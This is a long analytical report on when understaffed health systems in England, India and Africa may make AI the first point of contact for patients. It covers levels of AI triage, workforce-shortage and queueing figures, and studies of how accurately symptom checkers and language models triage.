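# Forecasting when public health systems short of staff will make AI the first point of contact

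## What first contact means and who answers patients now

The first point of contact in a health system is the person or system that first receives a patient's account of a problem and shapes what happens next. It may be a receptionist, a nurse on a helpline, a village health worker or a form in an app. Public health systems in England, India and much of Africa have too few clinicians to answer everyone who asks for help, and some governments have begun to put artificial intelligence (AI) between the patient and the clinician. To forecast when AI will become the usual first point of contact, we need to agree on terms and know who does the job today, because AI would take over from a very different person in each place.

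### Triage and its two kinds of error

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and which service they need. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), a plan for evaluating AI triage in England's National Health Service (NHS), describes the task at first contact as working out what kind of request a patient is making and directing the patient to the right service. The aim is rarely a diagnosis. The outcome, called a disposition, may be an ambulance, a general practitioner (GP) appointment, a pharmacy visit or self-care. In NHS Pathways, the rule-based question system behind England's urgent-care phone line, every disposition specifies a level of care and a time frame.

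Suppose a 58-year-old woman phones on a Sunday because her chest has felt tight for an hour. *Towards enhanced telephone triage for chest pain* lists dangerous possible causes, including a heart attack, a tear in the main artery and a clot in the lung, as well as muscular, digestive and psychiatric causes that need no urgent care. Most people taken to hospital by ambulance with chest pain do not have heart disease. Nobody can examine her or run a heart trace over the phone.

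If she is having a heart attack and is given a GP appointment for Tuesday, that is under-triage, meaning less urgent care than she needs. If she has strained a muscle and an ambulance comes, that is over-triage. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) points out that over-triage uses up scarce resources and can expose the patient to tests and treatments that carry their own risks.

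With a given set of questions, missing fewer emergencies usually means rating more people as urgent who don't need urgent care. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) followed 280 people who had phoned a Dutch out-of-hours GP service about chest pain. Within six weeks, 36 of them had a major event, meaning death or an urgent condition that needed hospital treatment. The national triage protocol had rated 35 of those 36 as urgent, a sensitivity of 97.2%. It had also rated as urgent 196 of the 244 people who had no such event, a specificity of only 19.7%. Compared with the protocol, a short checklist called the Marburg Heart Score, with a cut-off of two points, would have spared 20 people an unnecessary urgent response but missed three more major events. These callers were a fifth of those eligible and at higher risk than the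 rest, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary calls. The trade-off will still apply, and anyone who buys or builds a triage system has to decide how many unnecessary ambulances to accept to avoid missing one heart attack.

### Four levels of AI at first contact

"AI triage" can mean a tool that types up symptoms for a nurse or one that tells a patient to stay at home. Four levels keep these apart:

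- Level 0: a person, or fixed rule-based software, handles first contact without machine-learned AI.
- Level 1: AI takes the history and may suggest a disposition, but a clinician reviews every case.
- Level 2: AI gives some patients a disposition that no clinician reviews first.
- Level 3: Level 2 is the default route, which patients meet unless they opt out or are exempt.

At Level 0 the woman with chest pain speaks to a call handler who reads out fixed questions, and rules written in advance turn her answers into a disposition. NHS Pathways' *How it works* puts consciousness, breathing, choking and fits first, along with any serious condition the caller names herself, because people who say they are having a heart attack are often right. An alarming enough answer triggers an ambulance with no further questions. Otherwise the handler selects the chest on a body map and works down towards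 milder problems. Staff can still notice a mistake at this level, because the handler may hear her gasping and fetch a clinician, and clinicians have their own module for rechecking calls.

In England about half of callers go on to a clinician after the first stage, usually a nurse who phones them back. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians lowered the urgency in 74% of these calls and raised it in about 12%. Their judgement was better on the whole. Of the callers whom clinicians rated as needing care within two hours, 46% went to an emergency department in the next day, against 21% of those whom the first stage rated that way. But clinicians also lowered the urgency of some very sick people. The study traced 3,003 callers whom emergency departments later classed as needing immediate or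 very urgent care. The first stage had asked for care within an hour for 52.5% of them, and the clinicians for 23.2%. Clinical review therefore removes a great deal of over-triage and catches some under-triage, but it also adds some under-triage of its own, so having a clinician check every case is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

At Level 1 the AI questions the woman by text or voice, writes a summary, and may suggest a disposition. A nurse or GP reads the summary and decides. The clinician can overrule the suggestion but works from what the AI asked and recorded, and the summary may not show that a question was never asked. The woman also has to wait for someone to read it, which matters with chest pain. Shaw and colleagues placed NHS practice at this level in May 2026, when AI ordered and ranked requests and final decisions remained subject to human review.

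At Level 2 the AI answers her directly. If it wrongly advises rest at home, only she can catch the mistake in time, either by calling again when she gets worse or by not believing the advice. Anyone auditing the records will find the error later, if at all. A doctor in the emergency department sees an over-triaged patient within hours, but the service loses track of an under-triaged one unless she comes back. A cautious service could limit Level 2 to low-risk complaints and pass all chest pain to a person. Elsewhere, the NHS has already approved an AI physiotherapist that treats patients without supervision, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026).

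Level 3 involves the same kind of decision as an optional service, but for a wider group of patients. Because the AI is the default, its users include not only people who would have chosen it but also people who are frightened, confused, hard of hearing or poor at describing symptoms. The staffed line that might have caught a mistake is also likely to shrink once fewer people use it. Shaw and colleagues found that fully automated triage was not widespread in the NHS and still faced uncertainty over regulation, safety and liability.

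Level 0 is easy to confuse with Level 2 because it already includes answers that no clinician has seen. Under NHS (2020) guidance, anyone aged five or over can answer questions about their symptoms online and be told what to do next. Sexton and colleagues reported that 15% of phone callers were assessed as fit for self-care at the first stage. At Level 2, the answer comes from a machine-learned system instead of from rules that a doctor can read and correct. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), however, counted rule-based tools as AI in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*. All four of the real-world studies that met their criteria had tested such tools, so on the scale used here they are evidence about Level 0.

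### Who answers now

NHS 111 is England's telephone and online service for urgent problems that are not emergencies. Health Advisors with no clinical training answer the phone, following a script from the NHS Pathways software that they have no authority to depart from. Under the software's licence, they should receive ten weeks of instruction and supervised practice, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. Most countries with such lines staff them with nurses. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. Care at home was recommended in 0.9% of calls handled by advisors alone, who sent nearly all callers on to someone else, and in 31% of calls where a clinician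 took part. Clinicians saw a somewhat different mix of calls, but a very large gap remained after adjusting for age, deprivation and type of complaint.

In India the usual first contact is a health worker in the same room as the patient. eSanjeevani, the national telemedicine service, offers two routes to a doctor (Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, *eSanjeevani*). A patient can walk into a local health centre, where a Community Health Officer sets up a video consultation with a doctor at a larger hospital or medical college, or can reach a doctor from home by phone or laptop. Most consultations take the health-centre route. Press Information Bureau figures give 41.93 crore teleconsultations at the centres by 30 November 2025 (a crore is ten million). The whole service had passed 43 crore a week earlier, according to 5 Dariya News' *eSanjeevani facilitates over 43 cr telemedicine consultations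 till November* (2025). The two counts may not match exactly, but they suggest that few consultations came through the route from home. eSanjeevani already includes AI that structures the patient's information and suggests diagnoses to the doctor, according to the AI's developer, Wadhwani AI. This is clinical decision support, software that advises a health worker who still makes the decision.

In many African countries, the first person to hear a patient's problem is not a doctor. *The first-line physicians' practice in Kisangani city in Democratic Republic of Congo* traces this to the shortage of doctors after independence, when most African states gave other health staff some of the medical tasks in first-line care. Kenya and Uganda train clinical officers. In Nigeria, community health officers and community health extension workers make up 42% of primary care staff and nurses 8%, according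 to *Curriculum and training needs of mid-level health workers in Africa*. *The Role of Nurses and Community Health Workers* reports that in many communities a nurse is the only provider of primary care and also trains and manages the community health workers. Malawi's Ministry of Health also has a free, round-the-clock national hotline, Chipatala cha pa Foni ("health centre by phone"), which MSH's *Scaling Up the First Government-run Health Hotline in Africa* (2022) calls the first of its kind on the continent. A certified nurse gives callers information, counsel and referrals, according to The African's *One call away from a stronger health system* (2023).

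Putting AI "ahead of clinicians" would have a different effect in each of these three settings. In England it would replace a call handler who already comes before the clinicians and follows a machine's questions. The fair test there is whether AI sorts patients better than a cautious script does, and whether the nurse who phones back stays in place. At an Indian health centre, AI that questioned the patient would take over part of the work of someone who can see that she is grey and sweating. A doctor would still speak to her afterwards, as long as the consultation went ahead. On the home route, AI would be the only step between the patient and the doctor. On Malawi's hotline a clinician answers, so AI that gave callers a disposition would entirely replace clinical judgement. Where a village has no health worker within reach, AI would replace nobody and should be compared with no advice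 at all.

The same error rate could therefore be an improvement in one of these places and worse than current care in another. The levels also need a rule for the African cases, where a community health worker may act on software's advice without a clinician reviewing the case. Because the worker still makes the decision, these cases should count as clinical decision support rather than Level 2, which requires the AI itself to give the patient the disposition.

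### What a forecast has to fix

Two fair-minded judges could score the forecast "AI will be the first point of contact in the NHS by 2028" in opposite ways. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* promises every NHS App user an AI triage tool by April 2028. Even if NHS England keeps that promise in full, the judges could disagree about whether the forecast came true.

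The judges would first disagree about which level applies. Clow and Hope wrote in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* (May 2026) that AI-assisted triage in the app would include clinical review, which points to Level 1. Under the July announcement, the tool would either direct patients to a service or give clinicians the information to prioritise them. If it directs patients before a clinician has reviewed their case, that is Level 2. A forecast has to name the level, and whoever scores it has to find out whether the review comes before or after the patient gets an answer.

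The share of people who have access to a tool and the share of first contacts it handles are often confused in announcements. A tool can cover most of a country but handle few of its first contacts. Clow and Hope report that three in four people in England have the app, but only 27% of the population use it in a given month, and fewer still will open it because they feel ill. The share of contacts also depends on which contacts are counted. Indian health centres had recorded about 495 crore (4.95 billion) visits by the end of November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, or roughly twelve for every teleconsultation. Even if every teleconsultation used AI, that would be a small share of contacts once these visits were included.

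NHS England says that patients will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways, so the tool could be available to everyone while Level 3 is still some way off. Whether the tool is the default depends on what happens to patients who express no preference. Forecasters also need to specify which milestone they are dating, because a minister's announcement, the first patient, national availability and a given volume of use can be years apart.

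One forecast that judges could score is that, by 30 April 2028, at least 10% of the requests patients make to English general practices in a month will end in a disposition from AI that no clinician reviewed first, on a route patients can decline. The 10% is illustrative. Without the condition about clinical review, the forecast would fall to Level 1, and a much earlier date would be plausible. The forecast would rise to Level 3 and need a later date if the route were the default.

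## How staff shortages push governments towards AI

How soon AI takes over first contact depends partly on how much governments want it, and they usually want it because they lack staff. Queues form when more people ask for help than clinicians have time to see. Hiring would shorten the queues, but a GP takes about ten years to train and every new post permanently adds to the wage bill. Ministers therefore look for work they can take off existing staff. First contact is an obvious candidate because every patient goes through it and much of it is asking the same questions in the same order. A government can also promise an app by a given year, well before any extra medical students would qualify.

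Parts of this argument are weaker than they look, because health systems often lack funded posts rather than trained people, and shortening the wait for first contact can lengthen the wait for the care that follows.

### How large the shortages are

The World Health Organization (WHO) expects the world to be short of 11 million health workers in 2030. WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* compares this with a current workforce of more than 70 million and a 2022 projection of a 10 million shortage. *WHO report forecasts global shortfall of 11.1 million health workers by 2030* (Abdelaziz, 2026) takes its figure from WHO's 2025 statistics report. The shortfall is the gap between the number of workers needed to meet a population's health needs and the number likely to be available. It does not measure how many posts governments intend to pay for.

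More than half of the gap is in Africa. WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) puts the African Region's shortfall in 2030 at 5.85 million, revised down from 6.1 million. Adegoke's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (2026), a news article about the Horizon1000 programme for African clinics, gives a similar deficit of nearly six million for sub-Saharan Africa. (WHO's region is slightly different, since it includes Algeria and leaves out Sudan and Somalia.) In August allAfrica reported a projected shortage of more than six million, but that figure is for 2035 rather than 2030.

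The African Region had 5.72 million health workers in 2024, 46% of the number it needed. About 943,000 trained health workers there had no job that year, and hiring all of them would close about a sixth of the gap projected for 2030. WHO estimates that countries could close the whole gap by spending roughly $4 more per person per year. For a country of 14 million people, about the size of Rwanda, that is $56 million a year, more than the $50 million Horizon1000 has for AI in all its countries together. A health ministry that cannot afford the extra staff can still accept a share of the AI funding from a donor.

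In India the size of the shortage depends heavily on the definition. The Reserve Bank of India's *State-wise Health Infrastructure* lists 39,669 state-approved posts for doctors at rural primary health centres (PHCs) in 2022, of which 9,451, nearly a quarter, were vacant. Measured against the minimum of one doctor per centre, the shortfall was only 776. India's health minister gave parliament a similar vacancy figure in December 2024, according to Medical Dialogues' *9,354 Vacant Doctor Posts at Rural PHCs, 1,796 at Urban PHCs* (2024).

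Specialists are far scarcer. India's rural community health centres, the small hospitals to which primary centres refer patients, had 4,413 specialists in March 2023. They needed 21,964 under the national norm (ThePrint) and had 13,232 approved posts (Deccan Herald). None of Punjab's 84 rural centres had all four required specialists, according to government figures for 2023–24 reported in *Over 80 percent specialist doctor posts vacant in Punjab CHCs* (De Sarkar, 2026). By March 2024, India also had more than 139,000 Community Health Officers. Its worst shortages therefore come after first contact, which makes AI that saves doctors' time more attractive there than AI that replaces the health worker who sees the patient first.

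England's GP figures count full-time equivalents, each equal to 37.5 hours of work a week. By that measure, English practices employed 29,417 fully qualified GPs in October 2026, according to *Pressures in general practice* (2026), a page that the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, updates monthly. That is 53 more than in September 2015, while the number of registered patients has grown by about six million. Each GP now has 2,137 patients on average. The government uses a higher count. In *General Practitioners*, a parliamentary answer, the minister Kinnock (2026) gave 30,038 for February 2026, when the BMA had 28,895 in practices. A forecast that uses GP numbers therefore has to stay with one series.

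English GPs are also looking for work. In a 2025 BMA survey, 56% wanted more NHS hours and 15% could find no suitable GP work at all. The BMA, a union that campaigns for larger practice budgets, blames current budgets for the lack of work. Official figures also suggest that jobs are scarce. Of the trainees in their final year in 2024/25, 37% had no job with a practice or a local network of practices a year later.

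The exact size of NHS 111's staff shortage is unknown. In *NHS*, another parliamentary answer, the minister Smyth (2024) was asked in December how many call handlers the service had and gave no number because nobody had centrally validated the data. Healthcare Management's *Abuse and staff shortages causing NHS call handlers to quit* reports that 46% of NHS 111 staff at six ambulance services in England and Wales left in the three years to April 2024, according to figures the union Unison obtained. Call handlers took an average of 31 days of sick leave in the last of those years. Jones (2026), in *NHS 111 staff exodus*, puts turnover for that single year at 76% in Yorkshire and 44% in South Central. These rates are hard to reconcile with 46% over three years unless the other services lost far fewer people or the two measures count leavers differently. Even at the lowest of these rates, the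 service keeps paying for ten weeks of training for people who soon leave. Software looks cheap by comparison, although 72% of the staff Unison surveyed said better pay would help.

### Why diverting a few patients can cut waits so much

Governments hope that AI will relieve the staff without having to handle most patients. The simplest model of a queue shows why that is plausible. Suppose one call handler answers everyone in turn, and let u be the share of the handler's capacity in use. Then

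average wait = average time per call × u / (1 − u)

The term 1 − u is the share of the handler's time that is free, and only this spare time can absorb a run of long calls or a burst of callers. At u = 0.95, the factor u/(1 − u) is 0.95/0.05 = 19. If AI takes 10% of the callers, u falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the factor falls to 0.855/0.145, or about 5.9, which cuts the wait by more than two-thirds.

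In June 2026 the median call handler in England spent 320 seconds on a call from the start of triage to the end of the advice, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2026). If the average call also took that long, the wait would drop from 101 minutes to 31. NHS 111 answers most calls far faster, because many handlers share the queue and one of them is usually about to come free. Sharing shortens waits at any given u, and waits start to rise steeply only closer to full capacity.

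The formula holds only if callers arrive at random but at a steady average rate, call lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short calls and a few very long ones), and nobody hangs up. Diverted calls must also last as long as the others on average, although in practice AI would probably take the quick calls and leave staff with the slow ones. Most importantly, u must be below 1. Above that, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts, so there is no stable average to calculate.

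Calls to English general practices peak each morning, so they don't meet the formula's condition that arrivals be steady. Wessex LMCs' *January 2026 Productivity Overview* (2026) records 31.6 million calls to practices that month, 28% of them between 8am and 10am. If all the calls came between 8am and 6.30pm, the rate in those two hours was about one and a half times the average. A receptionist who was busy 95% of the time over the whole day would then receive 40% more calls in the first two hours than they could answer, leaving 48 minutes' worth of calls waiting at 10am. Diverting 10% of callers would cut that backlog to 31 minutes. This reduction of about a third is still worthwhile, but it is only about half of what the steady-state formula gives.

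### How new demand and onward referral cancel the gain

The 10% in the example has to be a net figure, because some people who would never have waited on hold will use an app, and the AI will send some of its patients to the staff. The table starts from the same handler and gives each change as a share of the original demand or of the patients diverted.

| What happens | u | Wait factor |
|---|---|---|
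| Before AI | 0.95 | 19 |
| AI diverts 10% and nothing else changes | 0.855 | 5.9 |
| AI diverts 10%, new demand on staff adds 5% | 0.903 | 9.3 |
| AI diverts 10%, new demand adds 5%, half of the diverted patients come back | 0.95 | 19 |
| AI diverts 10%, new demand adds 10%, a fifth of the diverted patients come back | 0.969 | 31 |

In the last row, patients wait longer than before the AI was introduced, even though it fully dealt with 8% of the original demand. Waiting times respond steeply to demand on staff, so a small increase in demand lengthens waits as sharply as a small diversion shortens them.

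England has run something close to a test of this, without AI. Since 1 October 2025, GP practices have had to keep online request forms open from 8am to 6.30pm. Patients sent 8.3 million requests that month and 9.9 million in June 2026, according to the BMA. Of the about 1,300 practices that answered its survey, 74% reported more work and 42% had cut face-to-face appointments. A health minister quoted by Pharmacy Business saw the same trend as a success, noting that approval of ease of access had risen from 61% in July 2024 to 77% in January 2026. Both can be right, because patients like being able to send requests throughout the day, but staff have to read them.

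The effect on the queue depends on how many of those requests replaced phone calls. Some clearly did, because 31% of patients in the 2026 GP Patient Survey had last contacted their practice online, up from 17% in 2024. But appointments also rose, from 377 million in the year to February 2026 to 389 million in the year to August. A growing and ageing population explains part of that rise. Practices with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer a union's survey. Induced demand looks real here, though nobody has measured how large it is. Not all of it is waste, because it includes people with serious problems who used to give up trying to get through by phone.

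NHS England reports that people completed 746,009 assessments on the NHS 111 website in June 2026, yet the number of 111 and 999 calls triaged by phone was 10.8% higher than a year earlier. Calls about heat and insect bites also surged that month, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the website. Still, the figures show that phone triage can increase even when many people use the website.

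Onward referral matters even more, because the scarcest staff are usually those who see patients after first contact. NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) counts 17.6 million final dispositions over the year. Only 9% were for self-care, while 43% sent the caller to primary care, 12% to an ambulance and 7% to a major emergency department. AI that reproduced these dispositions exactly would save call handlers' time but would not reduce demand for GPs or ambulances.

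Small errors in how cautious the AI is would then have large effects on the services it sends callers to. If one caller in a hundred got an ambulance instead of advice to stay at home, NHS 111 would request about 176,000 more ambulances a year, an increase of 8%. Clinicians currently assess 45% of triaged calls and, as the figures on clinical review showed, they usually lower the urgency. If AI replaced those clinicians as well as the call handlers, it would need to tell people they can wait as often as the clinicians do. That would be hard for a supplier to deliver, because it will be blamed for a missed heart attack but not for an unnecessary ambulance.

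### Whether the most starved systems will move first

At a meeting in Davos, Bill Gates said he expects AI in healthcare to spread faster in developing countries than in rich ones because "the need is so great" (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, argued at the same meeting that staff in middle-income countries will not resist AI for taking their jobs, because it makes up for people who "don't exist". In the Global Fund's work in Chad, for example, mobile clinics in refugee camps use AI to screen people for tuberculosis because there are no radiologists to read the scans.

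The example from Chad supports using AI to read scans, but it doesn't carry over easily to triage. Somebody else had already brought the clinic and the scanner, and the AI filled one gap in an existing service. The Global Fund has spent $170 million on such screening over four years. AI triage can correctly tell a woman with chest pain to go to hospital at once, but in a district with no ambulance and no doctor, she may have no way of getting there.

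The queueing model supports the same conclusion. A region with 46% of the workers it needs has a u of very roughly 2.2; the estimate is rough because many people who need care never ask for it. Diverting 10% of patients lowers u to 2.0, which is still twice what the staff can handle. Waits stay as long as people will tolerate, and those who won't wait go without care, whereas a fall in u from 0.95 to 0.855 shortens waits dramatically. AI could still help by identifying who most needs the few staff available, but a minister could not point to a dramatic fall in waiting times.

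Staff shortages also leave fewer people to catch the AI's mistakes. WHO reports that health workers in the African Region diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and treat 40% of those appropriately, so roughly a quarter of patients get both a correct diagnosis and appropriate treatment. A supporter of AI can fairly say that it would not need to be very accurate to do better. But these figures also mean that a health worker supervising the AI will often be unable to tell when it is wrong, and that a patient it refers correctly may still get the wrong treatment. Sands also warned that many African clinics lack an internet connection and some lack power.

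The claim that the missing workers "don't exist" is the weakest part of the case, given the 943,000 trained workers who cannot find a job. They would have good reason to object if a government bought software instead of hiring them. African health ministers have since committed to hiring. Their plan, adopted in August 2026, aims to add at least three million health workers by 2035 and cut unemployment in the sector from 27% to 13%, Down To Earth reported. If they find the money, governments will have less reason to turn to AI and more staff to supervise it.

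Cuts in foreign aid make money for health systems harder to find. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and other Western governments also cut their health and development budgets, by billions of dollars in all. Adegoke reports that the cuts pushed large donors such as the Gates Foundation towards approaches that promise to do more with less money, and that whether AI can make up for the lost aid is untested. The cuts give governments more reason to turn to AI, but they also reduce funding for the clinics, supplies and supervisors that AI services depend on. They also give private donors more say over when those services are introduced. Earlier technology projects in poor countries often faded once the first grant ran out, and AI services cost money for as long as they run. A donor-funded launch is therefore weak evidence that a service will still be operating three years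 later.

Staff shortages only partly explain why Horizon1000 is starting in Rwanda. The country has about one health worker per 1,000 people, against the four WHO recommends. But according to its technology minister, it has also extended internet access to around 97% of the population, has more than 60,000 community health workers and has nearly met a target of quadrupling its health workforce. Donors chose a country with a severe shortage and an unusually capable government. England has many more clinicians and has already set a date for AI triage in the NHS App. The health systems most likely to adopt AI early are short enough of staff to want it but have enough money, staff and connectivity to run it. Those with the fewest resources will probably get pilots early but wait much longer for a dependable national service.

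### The chatbots that patients already ask

Many patients already take health questions to AI without waiting for a government to decide whether to adopt it. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported in January that more than 40 million people a day put healthcare questions to ChatGPT, its general chatbot. In a given week, one in four of its 800 million regular users did so, or more than 200 million people. *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026) cites an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans said they had recently used AI tools for health questions.

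These are a company's figures about its own product, and they cover more than symptoms. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* reports that up to 1.9 million messages a week concern health insurance, though its headline wrongly gives the worldwide total as an American one. Other messages will come from students, carers and people who have already seen a doctor. The number of people who describe a new problem to ChatGPT before they tell anyone else must be well below 40 million a day, but even 4 million would be more than seventy times the 54,500 calls a day that NHS 111 receives.

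Seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. This timing suggests that many people turn to the chatbot when they cannot reach anyone else. More than 580,000 messages a week come from places over half an hour's drive from a hospital, though OpenAI concedes that AI will not reopen a closed hospital.

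When someone asks a chatbot about a new symptom and acts on the answer, the chatbot is their first point of contact in the full sense. It works like Level 2, but it cannot book an appointment or send an ambulance, and no health service has set how cautious it should be. It could lengthen or shorten public queues. A health service's records cover only the people who get in touch afterwards, so they cannot show how many others a chatbot reassured, rightly or wrongly.

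Because patients already use private chatbots, a minister can now defend an official AI tool within government as safer than those chatbots, which is easier than arguing that it is as safe as a nurse. A forecast about public health systems still has to exclude private chatbots. If it counted them, AI would already be the first point of contact for millions of people, and there would be nothing left to forecast about what governments do.

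## How AI triage works and how safe it has proved

Whether an official AI tool can answer patients without a clinician depends on how often it is wrong and for which patients. Recent AI models judge complete written cases fairly well. They do worse when they first have to get the facts from a patient, which is most of the work at first contact.

### From symptoms to a disposition

The oldest design is the fixed decision tree, such as NHS Pathways. In the guidelines that telephone nurses commonly use, the questions run from most to least urgent, and the first "yes" determines the recommended level of care. The same answers always lead to the same result. But a tree covers only the combinations its writers foresaw, so two mildly worrying answers may not trigger an alert even if together they are alarming. A patient who picks the wrong complaint at the start gets the wrong questions. Writers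 compensate by making the trees cautious. According to Shaw and colleagues, systems like NHS 111 may send patients to a higher level of care as a precaution when information is limited.

Other symptom checkers (apps that question patients and suggest where to go) work with probabilities. The app starts from how common a condition is among people like the caller and updates that figure after each answer, using Bayes' rule:

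new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common an answer is among people with the condition than among people without it. If 5% of callers like the 58-year-old woman with a tight chest are having a heart attack, her odds are 1 to 19. If she is sweating, and sweating is twice as common among callers having a heart attack as among the others, her odds rise to 2 to 19, a probability of 9.5%. If she also has pain spreading to her arm, and that is three times as common, her odds rise to 6 to 19, or 24%.

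The app also needs a threshold for action. If its designers consider a missed heart attack ten times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance, it should send an ambulance when the probability of a heart attack exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The woman would get one after her first answer. If they consider it five times as bad, the threshold is 17%, and she would get one only after her second answer. Two apps with identical medical knowledge can therefore give her different advice.

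This design fails when its probabilities come from the wrong population. An app built on data from England will underestimate the chance of malaria in a feverish child in Malawi. It also fails when symptoms tend to occur together. If most people who sweat also report arm pain, the arm pain adds little information, and multiplying the ratios for both symptoms makes the app's estimate far too certain.

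Neither of these designs has a strong record when patients use it alone. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* tested 22 apps in early 2020 on 45 written cases from a 2015 study. The median app got 55.8% right, compared with 59.1% five years earlier. The apps had also become less cautious. They made 1.11 over-triage errors for each under-triage error, down from 2.82, and missed more than 40% of emergencies. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found accuracy between 11.5% and 90.0% for apps, 57.8% and 76.0% for LLMs, and 47.3% and 62.4% for unaided lay people. The range for apps is so wide that a buyer can learn almost nothing about a particular app from a figure for symptom checkers in general. The LLMs in that review are at least a year and a half old.

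An LLM can follow a patient's own words instead of a menu, but its disposition is generated text that no fixed rule controls. Developers therefore put rules around it. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, describe a system that leaves the LLM only the reading:

1. The LLM takes the patient's age, sex and reason for calling from a nurse's note.
2. It picks one of 314 telephone guidelines for adults.
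3. It answers each question in that guideline true or false.
4. A fixed rule takes the most urgent "true" and gives the disposition attached to it.

On 566 written cases, this system chose the right disposition 95% of the time. The same model (GPT-5.2) without the guidelines was right 47% of the time, and most of its errors were over-triage. Pasting the right guideline into the prompt raised its accuracy to 90%, so most of the gain came from the guideline and the rest from the step-by-step procedure. On a subset of 50 cases, the system got 49 right (98%), while a panel of five expert nurses averaged 94.4%.

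The company that owns the guidelines also wrote the test cases, each designed to trigger a particular guideline question. On two outside sets of cases, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked the detail needed for triage without questioning the patient, which this system cannot do. It treats anything missing from the note as absent. If nobody recorded whether the woman's pain spreads to her arm, the system answers "false" and moves on towards less urgent care. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can answer "unknown" and then question the caller or hand over to a nurse.

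### Written cases and how to score them

In a widely reported test in January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave 60 cases to ChatGPT Health, the health version of OpenAI's consumer chatbot (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. The chatbot under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) and over-triaged cases that needed only home care 64.8% of the time.

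The 64 emergency responses covered two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged 17% of the time. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but failed on asthma that was still worsening. Human call handlers are also most likely to need help with emergencies that are still developing.

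Some of its answers also changed for reasons that should not matter. In cases where doctors would accept either of two levels, the recommendation changed in 3.3% of responses normally and in 13.3% when someone had played down the symptoms. For a patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, a crisis message appeared in all 16 attempts that described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added test results and vital signs. A fixed decision tree would not have this fault, because a laboratory result could not remove the question about suicide.

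At the time, the product ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI has since superseded. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the basic version of the same 60 cases. With the original instructions, the models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time and under-triaged emergencies 17% of the time. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might write them, under-triage was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

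Every "miss" in the free answers was classed as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, say, a glucose reading was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A doctor who reviewed a sample considered 20 of 23 safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline rate comes from the test format.

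That is a good reason not to quote 51.6% as the rate at which AI misses emergencies. Real services that use AI will face the same scoring problem, though. A chatbot can say "be seen today, and go to hospital if it gets worse", but the NHS has to send an ambulance or book an appointment, so somebody has to write the rule that decides which of the two follows from conditional advice.

### Getting the facts from the patient

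If a patient writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", the right response is to ask for more information, because the cause could be a skipped meal or a stroke. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) presents 500 cases, built from medical conversations, in which the facts come out in stages. It tested 11 models at 269 points in 123 of those cases. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised that to 33.5%. The models mostly recommended a non-urgent appointment instead.

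The same instruction left the models with very different balances between the two kinds of error:

| Model | Urgent cases not sent to urgent care | Patients sent to a professional unnecessarily or too soon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 14.6% |

The left-hand column is based on only 51 urgent points, of which GPT-5.5 missed five and Gemini Pro nineteen, so the order of the models is uncertain. But the trade-off is as clear in these four models as it was in the Dutch chest-pain study. A health service that chose a model for its low rate of missed emergencies could find its GP appointments filled with people the model should have asked another question before referring.

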